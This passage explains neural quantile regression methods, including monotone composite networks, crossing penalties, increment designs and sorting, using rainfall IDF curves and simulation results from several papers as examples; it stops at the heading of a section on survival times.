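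*Estimation of rainfall intensity–duration–frequency curves at ungauged locations using quantile regression methods* (Ouali and Cannon, 2018) uses yearly maxima from 564 Canadian stations for nine durations between five minutes and 24 hours, so each year adds only one observation per duration at each station. The data run from 1905 to 2013, but the average station has only about 26 years of data. If the years are independent, a 26-year record has a 77% chance of containing no storm above the true 100-year level, and a 26% chance of containing none above the 20-year level. Minimising the pinball loss on such a record gives the second-largest observation as the estimate of the 20-year storm, and the largest as the estimate of both the 50-year and the 100-year storm.

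Canada's standard method avoids this tie by fitting each record with a Gumbel distribution, a two-parameter family for maxima. But many places where people want to build drains have no rain gauge.

### Pooling neighbouring stations

Hydrologists estimate the curves for places without gauges by regional frequency analysis, which transfers information from similar places that have them. One older method divides each station's maxima by a scaling factor, such as their mean, and then fits a single distribution to the whole region. Several studies have questioned its assumption that the spread relative to the mean is the same across the region. Another older method estimates a quantity such as the 100-year storm at every station and then fits an ordinary regression to those estimates, including the poor ones from short records.

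Quantile regression skips the station-by-station step. It uses the yearly maxima as outcomes and each station's geography as inputs, so a station with ten years of data contributes ten observations, and its 100-year storm doesn't have to be estimated first. Ouali and Cannon used six inputs: longitude, latitude, elevation, terrain roughness, slope, and the direction the slope faces. They compared linear and nonlinear methods, both for choosing similar stations and for estimating the quantiles. Using nonlinear methods for both steps, with a quantile network as the estimator, gave the best results across Canada.

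Pooling stations adds less information than the number of observations suggests. Suppose a region has 20 stations with 26 years each, or 520 annual maxima for one duration. On average, about five of them exceed the true 100-year level, compared with about a quarter of one at a single station. But the six inputs never change at a given station, so the network is trained on only 20 combinations of them. For learning how elevation affects rainfall, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 520. A flexible network could fit the maxima at all 20 stations well and still be wrong at a site without a gauge, so a fair test leaves out whole stations rather than single years.

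Ouali and Cannon tested whether successive years at one station are correlated. For the 24-hour maxima, the test rejected independence at 9% of stations, against the 5% expected by chance. They found significant trends at only three stations. These checks support treating the years as roughly independent, but they don't cover the dependence between neighbouring stations in the same year, which record some of the same storms.

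### Estimates that contradict each other

Training a separate network for each return period can produce quantile estimates that cross. For example, the estimated 10-year storm at a site might be 46 mm/h and the 20-year storm only 43 mm/h, so an engineer designing for the rarer storm would build a smaller drain. Cannon (2017) uses this kind of rainfall estimate as the motivating example in *Non-crossing nonlinear regression quantiles by monotone composite quantile regression neural network*. He notes that small samples and nonlinear models make both crossing and overfitting worse.

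IDF curves from separate networks can also contradict each other across durations, because nothing prevents the estimated intensity from rising with duration. The most intense ten minutes of a year consist of two five-minute halves, and at least one is as intense as the full ten minutes. The yearly maximum for five minutes is therefore never below the one for ten minutes, and the same holds for their quantiles. This argument works whenever the longer duration is a multiple of the shorter, which covers every pair of neighbouring durations in the Canadian data except 10 and 15 minutes. An exception there would require an unusual storm with a lull in the middle. The average yearly maximum in the data falls from 76.5 mm/h over five minutes to 2.1 mm/h over 24 hours.

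### The quantile level as an input

Cannon's solution is the monotone composite quantile regression neural network (MCQRNN). It has a single output and takes the quantile level τ as an input, whereas a quantile head has one output per level. To get the 10-year storm, one enters 0.9 along with the geography of the site, and for the 20-year storm, 0.95.

With one hidden layer, the output is

q(τ, x) = c + Σⱼ exp(vⱼ) · S(exp(aⱼ) · τ + wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

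Here x contains the ordinary inputs, the sum runs over the hidden units, and S is a function that never decreases, such as the logistic function S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the numbers a, v, w, b and c. The calculation for one prediction goes as follows:

1. Each hidden unit multiplies τ by exp(a), which is positive whatever the value of a.
2. It adds the contribution of the ordinary inputs, whose weights w can have either sign.
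3. It passes the sum through S. A larger τ gives a larger sum, so it can't give a smaller result.
4. The output multiplies each unit's result by another positive number, exp(v), and adds them up.

Every step from τ to the output preserves order, so the prediction can never fall as τ rises, at any site and for any values that training may reach. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) traces the idea of exponentiated weights to earlier work on monotone networks. R Documentation's *Monotone composite quantile regression neural network (MCQRNN)*, the manual page for Cannon's software, warns that the guarantee is lost if S decreases anywhere.

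A network with one hidden unit can illustrate this. Its only ordinary input is elevation in kilometres, with weight −0.5. The other parameters are b = −2, c = 5, a = 1.10 and v = 3.69, so the two exponentials are about 3 and 40. For the 10-year storm at 400 metres, the sum inside the unit is 3 · 0.9 − 0.5 · 0.4 − 2 = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into 0.622, and the output is 40 · 0.622 + 5 = 29.9 mm/h.

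| Return period | Level τ | Output at 400 m (mm/h) | Output at 1,200 m (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 29.9 | 26.0 |
| 20 years | 0.95 | 31.3 | 27.5 |
| 100 years | 0.99 | 32.3 | 28.7 |

If a training step moved a from 1.10 to −1, the weight on τ would shrink from 3 to 0.37, and the outputs would move closer together but stay in the same order. Without the exponential, the weight could become −1, and the 100-year storm would be the smallest of the four.

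The last rows of the table show a weakness of this design. Between the 20-year and the 100-year storm, τ rises by only 0.04, so the output hardly changes. In the table, the step from the 20-year to the 100-year storm is only 9% as large as the step from the 2-year to the 10-year storm, compared with 87% in a Gumbel distribution. To follow a realistic upper tail, the network needs a unit that responds very steeply to τ near 1, and it can learn that steepness only from the few largest observations.

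Because τ is a numeric input, the network can also estimate rainfall for return periods that were not in its training grid. These estimates can't cross those for other return periods, but the data do not support estimates above the highest training level.

*A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) criticises the additional parameters in Cannon's design and instead penalises quantiles that cross. *Generative Quantile Regression with Variability Penalty* (2023) notes that networks with only non-negative weights may take longer to train. It splits the network into two parts, so that τ passes through positive weights while the other inputs first pass through a part with unconstrained weights. Cannon's network with one hidden layer already leaves the first-layer weights of the other inputs unconstrained.

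### Repeated rows

The training data contain each observation once for every level of the quantile grid, with the same inputs and outcome but a different τ. With 520 maxima and six return periods, the network trains on 3,120 rows. Each row's loss is the pinball loss at its τ, and the average over all rows equals the joint loss of a quantile head with the same grid.

The extra rows add no information about rainfall. If the region has had five storms above the true 100-year level, it still has five after each observation is copied six times. Any calculation that treats the rows as independent will overstate the precision of its results. Standard errors, for example, would be too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Cross-validation can also be misleading, because a random split may put one copy of a storm in the training set and another in the validation set, so that the network is tested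 on an outcome it was trained on.

R Documentation also describes a later option, based on work by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz in 2019, that draws random values of τ instead of using a fixed grid. This covers the quantile levels more densely but still uses data from the same storms.

### Borrowing strength

The design can still help when data are few, because all levels share the same weights. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, which means using observations that are informative about one quantity to improve the estimate of a related one.

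Suppose an extra kilometre of elevation lowers every quantile of the yearly maximum by the same amount. A separate model for the 0.99-quantile would have to estimate that effect from the few storms near the top of the distribution. With normal noise, the estimate's standard error would be about three times as large as at the median. A model with a shared effect can estimate it mainly from the central observations and apply it to the rare storms. But if the effect is really stronger for extreme storms than for ordinary ones, the shared estimate will be too weak for the extremes. Cannon's network falls between separate models and a fully shared effect. Its hidden units combine τ with the other inputs, so the effect of elevation can vary with the quantile level.

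Sharing also reduces the number of parameters. A standard network with six inputs and two hidden units (the default in Cannon's software) has 17. With nine durations and six return periods, a separate network for each combination would mean 54 networks and 918 parameters in total. A single network that takes τ and duration as two further inputs has 21. It would probably need more hidden units to describe all the curves, but even with ten it would have only 101 parameters.

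The order constraint can also reduce error on its own. Take the two contradictory estimates above, 46 mm/h for the 10-year storm and 43 for the 20-year storm, and suppose the true values are 42 and 47. The squared errors add up to 32. If a constraint moves both estimates to the midpoint, 44.5, the total falls to 12.5. This kind of correction never increases the total squared error as long as the constraint is true, because it moves the estimates to the nearest point of a convex set that contains the true values. The gain is largest in small samples, where contradictions are common, and disappears when there is enough data that the estimates are already in the right order, as they usually are in large samples.

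Cannon adds two constraints for rainfall. The first is that intensity must rise as duration falls, which the network can ensure by taking the negative of duration (or of its logarithm) as an input with positive weights, just like τ. The second is that rainfall can't be negative. The software accepts a lower limit for the outcome, and setting negative predictions to zero doesn't change their order.

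These constraints do not prevent overfitting across sites, because the weights on geography remain unconstrained. To limit it, the software offers a weight penalty, similar to the ridge regularisation that Gibbs and colleagues used for linear models. A logistic unit is nearly linear when the weights inside it are small, so a strong penalty makes the network almost linear, while a weak one lets it fit curves. The default penalty is zero, and the user has to choose a value, for instance by cross-validation on stations left out of training.

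### How well the network performed

Cannon first tested the network on synthetic data generated from several known functions and error distributions. The network outperformed the benchmark models, by the widest margin when the errors were not normal.

He then estimated IDF curves for places in Canada and compared the results with those of standard quantile networks. The constrained network gave more robust and more realistic estimates. The realism deserves less weight than the robustness, because the constraints guarantee before training that rainfall estimates are non-negative and correctly ordered by return period and duration. Even a network of this type with poor estimates would therefore look realistic. Accuracy depends on how well the shared weights describe sites outside the training set.

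### Smoothing the corner of the pinball loss

The pinball loss has a corner where the prediction equals the outcome, and elsewhere its curvature is zero. This is awkward for the default optimiser in Cannon's software, which uses curvature to decide how far each step should go. The software therefore replaces the absolute error |u| in the pinball loss by the Huber function, which is rounded near zero:

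H(u) = u² / (2ε), when |u| ≤ ε

H(u) = |u| − ε/2, when |u| > ε

The weights τ and 1 − τ stay as they were. Close to zero the gradient now changes gradually.

The rounding moves the fitted quantile slightly. For the sample 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the pinball loss puts the 0.9-quantile at 10. With ε = 1, the fitted value is 9.56. There, the four lower observations pull the prediction down with a total strength of 0.4, and the largest pulls it up equally, with a strength of 0.9 times its distance of 0.44 from the prediction. As ε shrinks, the fitted value returns to 10. R Documentation lists a default sequence of seven values, from 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) down to 2⁻³², for outcomes that the software has scaled to a standard deviation of one. Starting with the larger values makes the first fits easier, and at the smallest value the loss is practically the pinball loss. With a very large ε, the loss becomes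 an asymmetric squared error, so the same network can also estimate means and expectiles (the counterparts of quantiles for squared error).

*ConquerNet* (Luo, Wu and Wu, May 2026) applies a different kind of smoothing to much larger networks. It averages the pinball loss over small random shifts of the outcome, a method called convolution smoothing that statisticians had mostly used for linear models. A bandwidth h sets the size of the shifts. In effect, the method spreads each observation over a small range around its value. If the spread is uniform and h = 1, the fitted quantiles of the five observations at levels 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 are 10, 10.5 and 10.9. Without smoothing, all three are 10, so the differences come entirely from the choice of h.

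Luo and colleagues proved a guarantee for their smoothed networks. Let s measure the smoothness of the true quantile function and d the number of inputs. With high probability, the average squared error is then at most a constant times

(log n)³ · n^(−2s/(2s + d))

No method can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor for all functions of this smoothness. The theorem assumes independent observations, a network whose size grows suitably with n, a small enough bandwidth, and a density that stays above some positive number near the quantile.

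The guarantee is of little use for small samples. With five inputs and s = 2, the expression falls only from 15.3 at n = 1,000 to 13.0 at n = 10,000, because the logarithm offsets most of the gain from the larger sample. The constant is also inversely proportional to the lower limit on the density, so it is largest at the outer quantile levels. Earlier work had already shown that networks trained on the plain pinball loss reach almost the same rate. Smoothing is meant to help gradient descent find a good network, but the theorem describes the network with the lowest training loss, so that benefit has to be tested in experiments.

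### ConquerNet at three sample sizes

Luo and colleagues simulated three scenarios with two or five inputs and heavy-tailed noise. They trained a network with five hidden layers and one with ten, each with more than 20,000 weights, at five quantile levels. Their baseline was the unsmoothed network from *Quantile regression with deep ReLU Networks* (2020). For each setting they ran 50 repetitions and measured the squared distance between the predicted and the true quantile. They tried three shapes of smoothing, so each sample size gives 90 comparisons with the baseline. Counting the ones in which smoothing had the lower average error gives this picture:

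| Training observations | Levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Levels 0.05 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 of 54 | 7 of 36 |
| 5,000 | 43 of 54 | 22 of 36 |
| 10,000 | 46 of 54 | 31 of 36 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise the gains at high and low quantiles, and their results with 10,000 observations support this. With 1,000 observations, smoothing made no clear difference at the central levels and usually increased the error at the outer ones. In the second scenario, for example, the five-layer baseline had an error of 0.79 at level 0.95, while the three smoothed versions had errors between 0.86 and 1.15. Luo and colleagues call 1,000 observations inadequate for networks of this size.

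Individual comparisons are noisy. The largest gain is in the first scenario, where smoothing reduced the ten-layer baseline's error at level 0.95 with 10,000 observations from 0.388 to about 0.07. But the baseline error has a standard error of 0.31, so a few failed runs probably account for most of it. Avoiding such failures is useful, but it doesn't mean that smoothing improves the estimate in a typical run.

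Smoothed networks also took about 80% of the baseline's training time, mainly because they used early stopping and the baseline did not. When Luo and colleagues trained the smoothed networks for the full number of passes, the errors hardly changed, so early stopping does not explain the gains in accuracy. On real data the differences were tiny. For the median body mass index of about 35,000 men, the baseline had a pinball loss of 2.7387 on held-out data, and the smoothed versions had losses between 2.7384 and 2.7403.

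Borrowing strength across quantile levels had a much larger effect in the same simulations. In an additional experiment, Luo and colleagues trained all five levels jointly, building each quantile as the one below it plus a positive increment so that the quantiles could not cross. The table gives the average squared error of the unsmoothed five-layer network in the second scenario, first with a separate network for each level and then with joint training.

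| Level | Separate, n = 1,000 | Joint, n = 1,000 | Separate, n = 10,000 | Joint, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.829 | 0.183 | 0.170 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 0.75 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 0.787 | 0.261 | 0.167 | 0.064 |

At level 0.95, joint training with 1,000 observations was slightly more accurate than separate training with 5,000, which had an error of 0.275. With 1,000 observations, joint training cut the baseline's error at the outer levels by 50% to 78% in every scenario and for both networks. At the central levels, the change in error ranged from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about a quarter. Adding smoothing to the joint fit in the table changed the error at level 0.95 from 0.261 to between 0.236 and 0.263, depending on the shape.

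The experiment both trains the quantiles jointly and prevents them from crossing, so it doesn't show how much each change contributes. It also uses increments instead of Cannon's extra input, and its networks are hundreds of times larger than his. Still, it supports his reasoning for short rainfall records: when there are few observations in the tail, tying the outer quantiles to the central ones helps far more than smoothing the corner of the loss.

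## Crossing quantiles in tests where the true distribution is known

The ConquerNet simulations did not separate the effect of training one network for all levels from the effect of preventing crossings. Simulations by Brettin and Zanna help separate the two by comparing four quantile networks that all train jointly on the same grid but differ in how they weight the levels and how they treat crossing. Because Brettin and Zanna generated the data, they could compute the true quantiles and measure the error against them at each level.

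Each of their three data sets has one input and one outcome:

- In the Gumbel data, the outcome is the square of a normally distributed input plus noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail above than below.
- In the beta data, outcomes lie between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 when the input is low, near 1 when it is high, and at both ends when it is in the middle.
- In the valley data, a particle moves at random through a landscape with three valleys, and the network predicts one coordinate of its position from the other. At some inputs the outcomes gather around one value, and at others around two.

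Each network had 10,000 observations for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and output quantiles at 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95. Results depend on the random starting weights, so Brettin and Zanna trained each type of network 100 times, with different starting weights each time.

### Why neighbouring outputs cross

Fitted quantiles do not cross when the model has no inputs, because each is one of the sorted observations, and the observation for a higher level is never smaller. With inputs, each output is a function with its own error that varies with the input. Two neighbouring outputs cross wherever the lower one's error exceeds the higher one's by more than the true gap between them.

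Suppose both errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s and have correlation r. If the true gap is g, the probability of a crossing is

Φ(−g / (s · √(2(1 − r))))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a standard normal outcome, the gap between the quantiles at levels 0.5 and 0.55 is 0.126. If s is 0.1 and the errors are independent, the two outputs cross 19% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, they cross only about 0.25% of the time, although each output is just as inaccurate as before. This is one reason why joint training reduces crossing: outputs that share their earlier layers tend to be wrong in the same direction.

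Crossing is especially likely with the beta data. When the input is 0, the true quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.1 are about 0.0000002 and 0.000008, and the five lowest of the 19 quantiles are all below 0.001. A network can estimate all five very accurately and still put them in the wrong order. At the other end of the input range, the five highest quantiles are close together just below 1.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish crossings due to estimation error from crossings due to a model of the wrong form. They recommend a more flexible model for the second kind, since straight lines fitted to curved quantiles may cross however much data there is. Neural networks are flexible, so estimation error, which includes the effects of imperfect training as well as noise in the sample, is the more likely cause here. In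 the valley data, about 20% of the training runs without a penalty on crossing produced crossings. These runs differed only in their starting weights, so the data alone did not determine whether quantiles crossed.

The joint loss does little to prevent small crossings. In the earlier example, a drive forecast had a 0.9-quantile of 52 minutes and a 0.95-quantile of 50. Swapping the two values lowers the sum of their pinball losses by the difference in levels times the difference in values, 0.05 · 2 = 0.1, whatever the outcome, or by about 0.005 minutes when averaged over 19 levels. A perfect forecast of a normally distributed drive time with a standard deviation of 10 minutes has an expected joint loss of about 3 minutes, so correcting the order would improve the loss by less than 0.2%.

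### A penalty for the wrong order

Brettin and Zanna's own network adds a penalty to the loss. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the penalty is the amount by which the lower level's output exceeds the higher level's, or zero if they are in order. A constant η sets its strength:

total loss = weighted pinball losses + η · (sum of the excesses)

In the example of 52 and 50 minutes, the penalty is 2η. If the drive takes 60 minutes and both levels have weight 1, the pinball gradients are −0.9 and −0.95, so a training step without the penalty raises both outputs by nearly the same amount and leaves them crossed. The penalty adds η to the first gradient and subtracts η from the second. With η = 1, the gradients become +0.1 and −1.95, so the step lowers the 0.9-quantile slightly and raises the 0.95-quantile. Once the outputs are in order, the penalty and its gradient are zero.

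*Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (2022) had already proposed a penalty of this kind for networks, although Brettin and Zanna present theirs as new. The earlier paper proves that the penalty causes no bias with unlimited data, because the true quantiles minimise the pinball loss and never cross, so they also minimise the penalised loss. For finite data, it describes a trade-off between preventing crossings and producing accurate prediction intervals. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) extends the idea from a finite grid of levels to all levels, by penalising a network wherever its prediction falls as the level rises.

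A crossing penalty does not guarantee that quantiles won't cross at new inputs, because training computes it only at the training inputs. Even there, a small crossing may remain if removing it would increase the pinball loss by more than it would reduce the penalty.

### A first value plus positive increments

Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020), in *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks*, began with a strict constraint: at every training input, a higher level must have a higher prediction. Such constraints are difficult to combine with training in small random steps, so they changed the outputs instead:

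1. The network outputs one number h for each level.
2. The first number is the lowest quantile.
3. The function log(1 + eʰ), known as softplus, turns every other number into a positive increment.
4. Each quantile is the one below it plus its increment.

Suppose the network outputs 28, 8 and 14 for the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Softplus hardly changes numbers this large, so the increments are 8 and 14 minutes and the quantiles are 28, 36 and 50 minutes. If a training step changed the last output to −3, its increment would shrink to 0.05 and the 0.9-quantile would be 36.05, still above the median. Madrid Padilla and colleagues found softplus numerically more stable than the plain exponential eʰ, which would turn an output of 14 into an increment of 1.2 million.

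In this design, the first number is part of every quantile, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all levels. With 19 levels, that sum is −9.5 when the outcome is above every prediction, while the last increment's gradient is at most 0.95 in magnitude. The lowest quantile therefore responds to errors across the whole distribution. Very small gaps are also hard to learn. A gap of 0.00001, as in parts of the beta data, requires h to be about −11.5, where the slope of softplus is also about 0.00001, so gradient descent hardly changes h.

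Cannon's monotone network, from the rainfall example, also rules out crossings by design, but uses the level as an input instead of adding increments.

### Sorting during or after training

A network can sort its outputs in every training step before it computes the loss. In the drive-time example, the outputs 52 and 50 become 50 for level 0.9 and 52 for level 0.95. If the drive takes 51 minutes, sorting reduces the sum of the two pinball losses from 1.05 to 0.95. The gradient is then −0.9 for the output that produced 50 and +0.05 for the output that produced 52. The network must also sort its outputs when it forecasts after training. The order of the outputs can change from one input to another, so an output isn't tied to one level.

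It's simpler to train without any restriction and sort the quantiles in each forecast afterwards. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that sorting never increases the total estimation error. Suppose the true quantiles at two levels are 4.2 and 4.6, and the network predicts 5 and 4. The absolute errors are 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4. Sorting the predictions to 4 and 5 reduces the errors to 0.2 and 0.4, a total of 0.6.

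The signed errors show why the theorem holds. They are +0.8 and −0.6 before sorting, and −0.2 and +0.4 afterwards. Both pairs add up to 0.2 because sorting only swaps the predictions, but the errors after sorting lie between the two original errors. The absolute value and the square are convex functions, and when two numbers move closer together while their sum stays fixed, the total of a convex function over them never increases. A longer list can be sorted by a series of such swaps, none of which increases the total absolute or squared error.

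The theorem holds for any sample size and any estimation method. It covers errors raised to any power from one upward, including absolute and squared errors, as well as the largest error. A companion paper, *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2007), gives conditions under which sorting strictly reduces the error. Squared error strictly falls if the prediction decreases over a range of levels where the true quantile increases, but absolute error may stay the same. If the predictions were 7 and 6 instead of 5 and 4, the total absolute error would be 4.2 both before and after sorting. The error at the higher level would rise from 1.4 to 2.4, so sorting can make an individual quantile worse.

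The correction in the rainfall section instead moves two crossed estimates to their midpoint. In this section's first example, that would give 4.5 at both levels and a total error of 0.4, which is lower than with sorting. If the true values were 4 and 5, sorting would remove the error, while the midpoint would leave a total of 1.0. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that averaging suits nearly flat functions and sorting suits steep ones, such as typical quantile functions. In a simulation modelled on their earnings data, sorting did significantly better.

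### Results on the simulated data

Brettin and Zanna counted a test forecast as crossed if any of its 19 quantiles was out of order, however slightly. On the beta data, the penalty reduced the average share of crossed forecasts from more than 25% to less than 3%. On the valley data, 98 of the 100 penalised networks produced no crossings.

The penalised network also had slightly lower errors on average than the networks without a penalty. Brettin and Zanna suggest that the penalty makes training more stable. The small size of the improvement fits the calculation above, because many crossings involve quantiles that are close together, and putting them in order changes their values very little.

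The increment network never produced a crossing, but it estimated the quantiles less accurately than the other networks on all three data sets. Brettin and Zanna attribute this to instability from adding up the increments. All four networks trained jointly, and increments increased the error, so the gain from joint training in the ConquerNet experiment probably came from using one network for all levels rather than from increments. However, the two sets of simulations differ in their data and sample sizes.

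Weighting the levels made little difference. For a standard normal outcome, the expected pinball loss at the true quantile equals the density there. With z for the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, a weight in inverse proportion to this loss should be proportional to

exp(z² / 2)

This gives a weight of 1 at the median and 3.87 at both level 0.05 and level 0.95. The formula in Brettin and Zanna's paper seems to lack the square, probably because of a misprint. Without the square, the weights would be 0.44 at level 0.05 and 2.28 at level 0.95, which would favour the upper quantiles for no reason. If the experiments did use that version, they tested a lopsided weighting and don't show whether the intended one helps.

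### Linear and Gaussian forecasts

Brettin and Zanna also compared their network with linear quantile regression and with a Gaussian head. On the Gumbel data, linear regression had large errors at every quantile level, because a straight line can't follow the square of the input. The Gaussian head was reasonably accurate near the centre and less so in the tails. Even a Gaussian head trained perfectly on unlimited data would have errors in the tails. The true 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles of standard Gumbel noise are −1.10 and 2.97, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts them at −1.53 and 2.69.

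The beta data violated the assumptions of both methods. Linear regression predicted the median well because the median is nearly a straight line, but it missed the outer quantiles. In the middle of the input range, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance has a 0.95-quantile of 1.03, although no outcome can exceed 1. On the valley data, a single normal distribution could not represent two separate clusters of outcomes.

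The penalised network had the lowest average CRPS on all three data sets, close to the score of the true distribution. Brettin and Zanna resampled their test sets to find out how many outcomes were needed to detect such differences in CRPS. A few hundred were enough to show that the linear forecasts of the Gumbel data were worse than the true distribution, but the Gaussian forecasts of the beta data required about 1,000. They could not distinguish the penalised network from the true distribution even with samples of 10,000. However, they drew the samples with replacement from only 1,000 outcomes, so the largest ones contain many repeats and are no substitute for a larger test set.

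### Temperature and rainfall

With real observations, the true quantiles are unknown, so forecasts can be judged only by their scores and coverage. Brettin and Zanna forecast daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations from sea-level air pressure and two measures of the pressure pattern higher in the atmosphere. They trained a separate network for each station on at least 10,950 days up to 2010 and tested it on 1,107 to 1,827 days from 2016 to 2020.

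The penalised network had a lower CRPS than linear quantile regression at 1,477 stations, and the difference was statistically significant at 950 of them. It did better than the Gaussian head at only 836 stations, or 56%, and the difference was significant at 19. So few differences were significant partly because Brettin and Zanna compared average scores from different resamples of the days, and random variation between resamples obscured the difference between the networks. Scoring both networks on the same resampled days would probably detect smaller differences.

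Coverage gave some evidence in favour of the quantile network. With 19 correct quantiles, each of the 20 ranges between and around them should contain 5% of the outcomes. At 278 of 350 stations in the Americas, the penalised quantile network came closer to these shares than the Gaussian head. Its advantage in CRPS was also more common where the inputs were moderately informative. At stations where a network trained to predict the mean explained between 30% and 70% of the variance in temperature, the quantile network scored better 73% of the time. At other stations, a Gaussian was often adequate.

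The results for rainfall were much clearer. Brettin and Zanna used 176,224 training observations from a satellite mission, with atmospheric conditions and the area of different types of rain as inputs. On 22,028 test observations, the penalised network had by far the best CRPS. Both the linear and the Gaussian forecasts scored worse than a network that output a single number, so a badly specified distribution was less useful than a point forecast. About 500 test observations were enough to show the quantile network's advantage. Brettin and Zanna did not test a family restricted to non-negative amounts, such as the gamma distribution, so the comparison does not rule out all distributional heads.

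### A network built around the average quantile

Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, keep the positive gaps but start from the average of all the quantiles instead of the lowest one. One part of their network outputs this average, and another outputs the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. To make the gaps positive, they use a function that equals x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and eˣ for negative x.

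With an average of 38 minutes and gaps of 8 and 14 minutes, the three quantiles are 28, 36 and 50, the same as in the increment example. If the last gap grows from 14 to 17, the increment network moves only the top quantile, from 50 to 53, while the network of Shen and colleagues keeps the average at 38 and moves all three quantiles, to 27, 35 and 52.

They tested it on six simulated models with the same 19 levels as Brettin and Zanna. The training sets were much smaller, with 512 or 2,048 observations plus a quarter as many for validation. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average absolute error of the predicted quantiles for three of the models. In the wave data, the outcome oscillates with a single input and its spread grows. In the angle data, the median has a sharp bend and the spread shrinks to zero at both ends of the input range. The single-index data have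 eight inputs.

| Data | Level | Average and gaps, n = 512 | Increments, n = 512 | Unconstrained, n = 512 | Average and gaps, n = 2,048 | Increments, n = 2,048 | Unconstrained, n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 0.05 | 0.221 | 0.416 | 0.284 | 0.135 | 0.319 | 0.151 |
| Wave | 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.194 | 0.228 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.130 |
| Wave | 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.301 | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.168 |
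| Angle | 0.05 | 0.131 | 0.172 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| Angle | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Angle | 0.95 | 0.124 | 0.153 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Single index | 0.05 | 0.621 | 0.473 | 0.556 | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Single index | 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.240 | 0.291 | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| Single index | 0.95 | 0.602 | 0.571 | 0.637 | 0.467 | 0.460 | 0.480 |

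Shen and colleagues conclude that their network generally outperforms the others, but the ranking depends on the data. On the wave data, its error at level 0.05 was 22% lower than the unconstrained network's with 512 observations and 11% lower with 2,048. On the angle data, the unconstrained network was more accurate than theirs at all 19 levels and both sample sizes. On the single-index data, the increment network had lower errors than theirs at every level.

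In the angle data, the true quantiles meet at the ends of the input range, and strictly positive gaps can only approximate that. This may partly explain the results, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because quantiles also meet in the single-index data, where increments did well. Shen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used their network to estimate 200 quantiles of the future score in Atari games. Many gaps were close to zero, so they switched to a function that allows gaps of exactly zero.

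The increment network's errors on the wave data support the concern about its first output. The true distribution is symmetric at every input, so levels 0.05 and 0.95 should be equally difficult. Yet with 2,048 observations, the network's error was 0.319 at level 0.05 and 0.143 at level 0.95. The imbalance was even larger on data from a simple linear model with one input and symmetric noise. Quadrupling the sample reduced the error at level 0.95 from 0.298 to 0.188, but at level 0.05 only from 0.604 to 0.586. This suggests that the error at level 0.05 comes mainly from the design or the training procedure rather than a shortage of observations.

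Shen and colleagues also proved that their network approaches the true quantiles at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. As with the ConquerNet guarantee, these factors make the bound uninformative for small samples. With one input and a quantile function of smoothness 2, the part of the bound that depends on the sample size n, (log n)⁷ · n^(−0.8), increases until n reaches about 6,300, although the measured errors decreased as the sample grew from 512 to 2,048 observations.

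### What a crossing reveals about the fit

A crossing proves that a forecast is wrong, even if nobody knows the true quantiles. If the prediction at the lower level exceeds the one at the higher level by c, their absolute errors add up to at least c plus the gap between the true quantiles. For the drive-time predictions of 52 and 50 minutes, the errors total at least two minutes, so at least one prediction is wrong by a minute or more. Counting crossings doesn't require observed outcomes either, so it is an easy check on any model that outputs quantiles, including a pretrained one.

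The size of the crossings matters more than their number. In the beta data, a crossing of 0.00001 near the edge of the range is harmless for almost any purpose, but it still counts towards the 25%. Large crossings that cluster in one part of the input range are more serious, because they suggest that the network has too few observations there or has fitted their noise.

Correctly ordered quantiles are weak evidence of a good fit. A network that predicts every quantile ten minutes too low produces no crossings, and neither does a Gaussian head fitted to skewed data.

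Sorting does not remove errors that neighbouring levels share. It does not change how many predicted quantiles lie at or above a given outcome, so the coverage averaged over all levels stays the same. Sorting can widen the interval between the lowest and highest quantiles if one of them was out of order, but it cannot narrow it. Chernozhukov and colleagues also showed that, in large samples and when the model's limiting quantiles are in order, sorted estimates have approximately the same distribution as the original ones. Their standard errors are then about the same, and so is any under-coverage that those errors cause.

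Before sorting predicted quantiles, a forecaster should record how large the crossings are and where they occur. Networks that keep quantiles in order by design do not provide this information, so a forecaster can find their errors only by testing them on new outcomes. If coverage is too low after sorting, the forecaster can apply a conformal correction.

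## How many quantile levels to train: survival times

The networks in the previous section had 19 quantile levels, while other forecasters use five or 99. A finer grid of levels describes the distribution in more detail, but every level has to be estimated from the same observations, so a small sample may not justify the extra levels. Survival times are a good case for studying this choice because the data contain only part of the outcome for many patients, and one algorithm uses the grid to fill in the rest.

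### What a grid approximates

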